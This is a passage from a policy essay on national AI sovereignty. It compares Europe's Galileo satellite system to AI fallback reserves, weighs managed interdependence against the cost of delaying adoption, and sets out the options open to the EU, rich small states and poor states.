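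For this money, Europe got a signal that it controls, including an encrypted service for governments. Civilian users also got better accuracy, because most new phones combine Galileo with GPS. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, phones continued to navigate with GPS. One of the main reasons for building Galileo was to protect Europe in case the United States cut off its access to GPS. The United States has never done so, but the protection is still valuable as insurance.

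Galileo also shows a risk of pooling. British companies helped build it, but Britain lost access to the encrypted service when it left the EU. Countries that share an AI reserve should agree in advance what a departing member can keep.

Woodward and Rogoyski consider the parallel with AI close, because the possibility of losing GPS led even American allies to build alternatives. But a navigation satellite can work for more than a decade and serve an extra user at almost no cost, whereas an AI model may be out of date within two years and uses computing power for every answer. Europe's Galileo system is therefore a better argument for a reserve of computers and open weights than for a European frontier model, which Europe would have to keep replacing.

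### Can dependence be the better choice?

A fallback can waste money if every country buys computers it rarely uses. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues warn of duplicated and stranded public investment in *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026), and conclude that almost no country could control every part of its AI supply. They propose "managed interdependence", in which a country works out where it depends on others, fixes what it can afford to fix, and relies on a range of suppliers and partners for the rest. They also want technical standards and purchasing rules that make it easier to change suppliers. Their institutions receive money from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would lose business if countries tried to do without them.

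Delaying adoption may cost even more than duplication. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Tony Blair Institute's view that countries will fall behind mainly because they fail to use available AI. Suppose foreign AI brings the country in the earlier example $20 million a day compared with never having adopted it. A week's delay would then cost it $140 million, more than the $90 million it can expect to lose to cut-offs in a year. It would do better to adopt the foreign model now and build the fallback afterwards. This comparison leaves out the concessions a supplier's government could win just by threatening a cut-off, but those would have to be very large to justify going without AI.

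The partners in managed interdependence are rarely equal, so the weaker one may still lose access if the stronger one changes its mind. The approach is sound as long as the country also keeps something it can use without its partners' permission, such as a stored model and the computers to run it.

### A large bloc, a rich small state and a poor state

The European Union can use all five options. If a cut-off would cost it $1 billion a day, the fallback in the earlier example would be worth up to $1.4 billion a year, enough to rent about 55,000 chips. The EU could require the gigafactories it subsidises to give hospitals and power grids priority in an emergency. It can bargain with its large market and ASML, which gives it a better chance than most countries of getting a binding promise of notice. Its main difficulty may be getting 27 governments to agree on whose services come first.

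A rich small state such as Singapore or Norway can pay for chips and specialists but has a much smaller market to bargain with. It should probably rely less on American promises and more on its own reserve, with at least two stored models from different countries. It can move faster than a bloc because one government makes the decisions. Sharing evaluations with similar countries would save money without making its emergency service depend on their consent.

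If a poor state uses so little AI that a cut-off would cost only $500,000 a day, the same fallback is worth about $720,000 a year, less than half the cost of running one copy of Kimi K3. Such a state may do better with small models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less. A rural clinic could use one to translate instructions for patients even during internet outages, which are likely to be far more common than American export orders.
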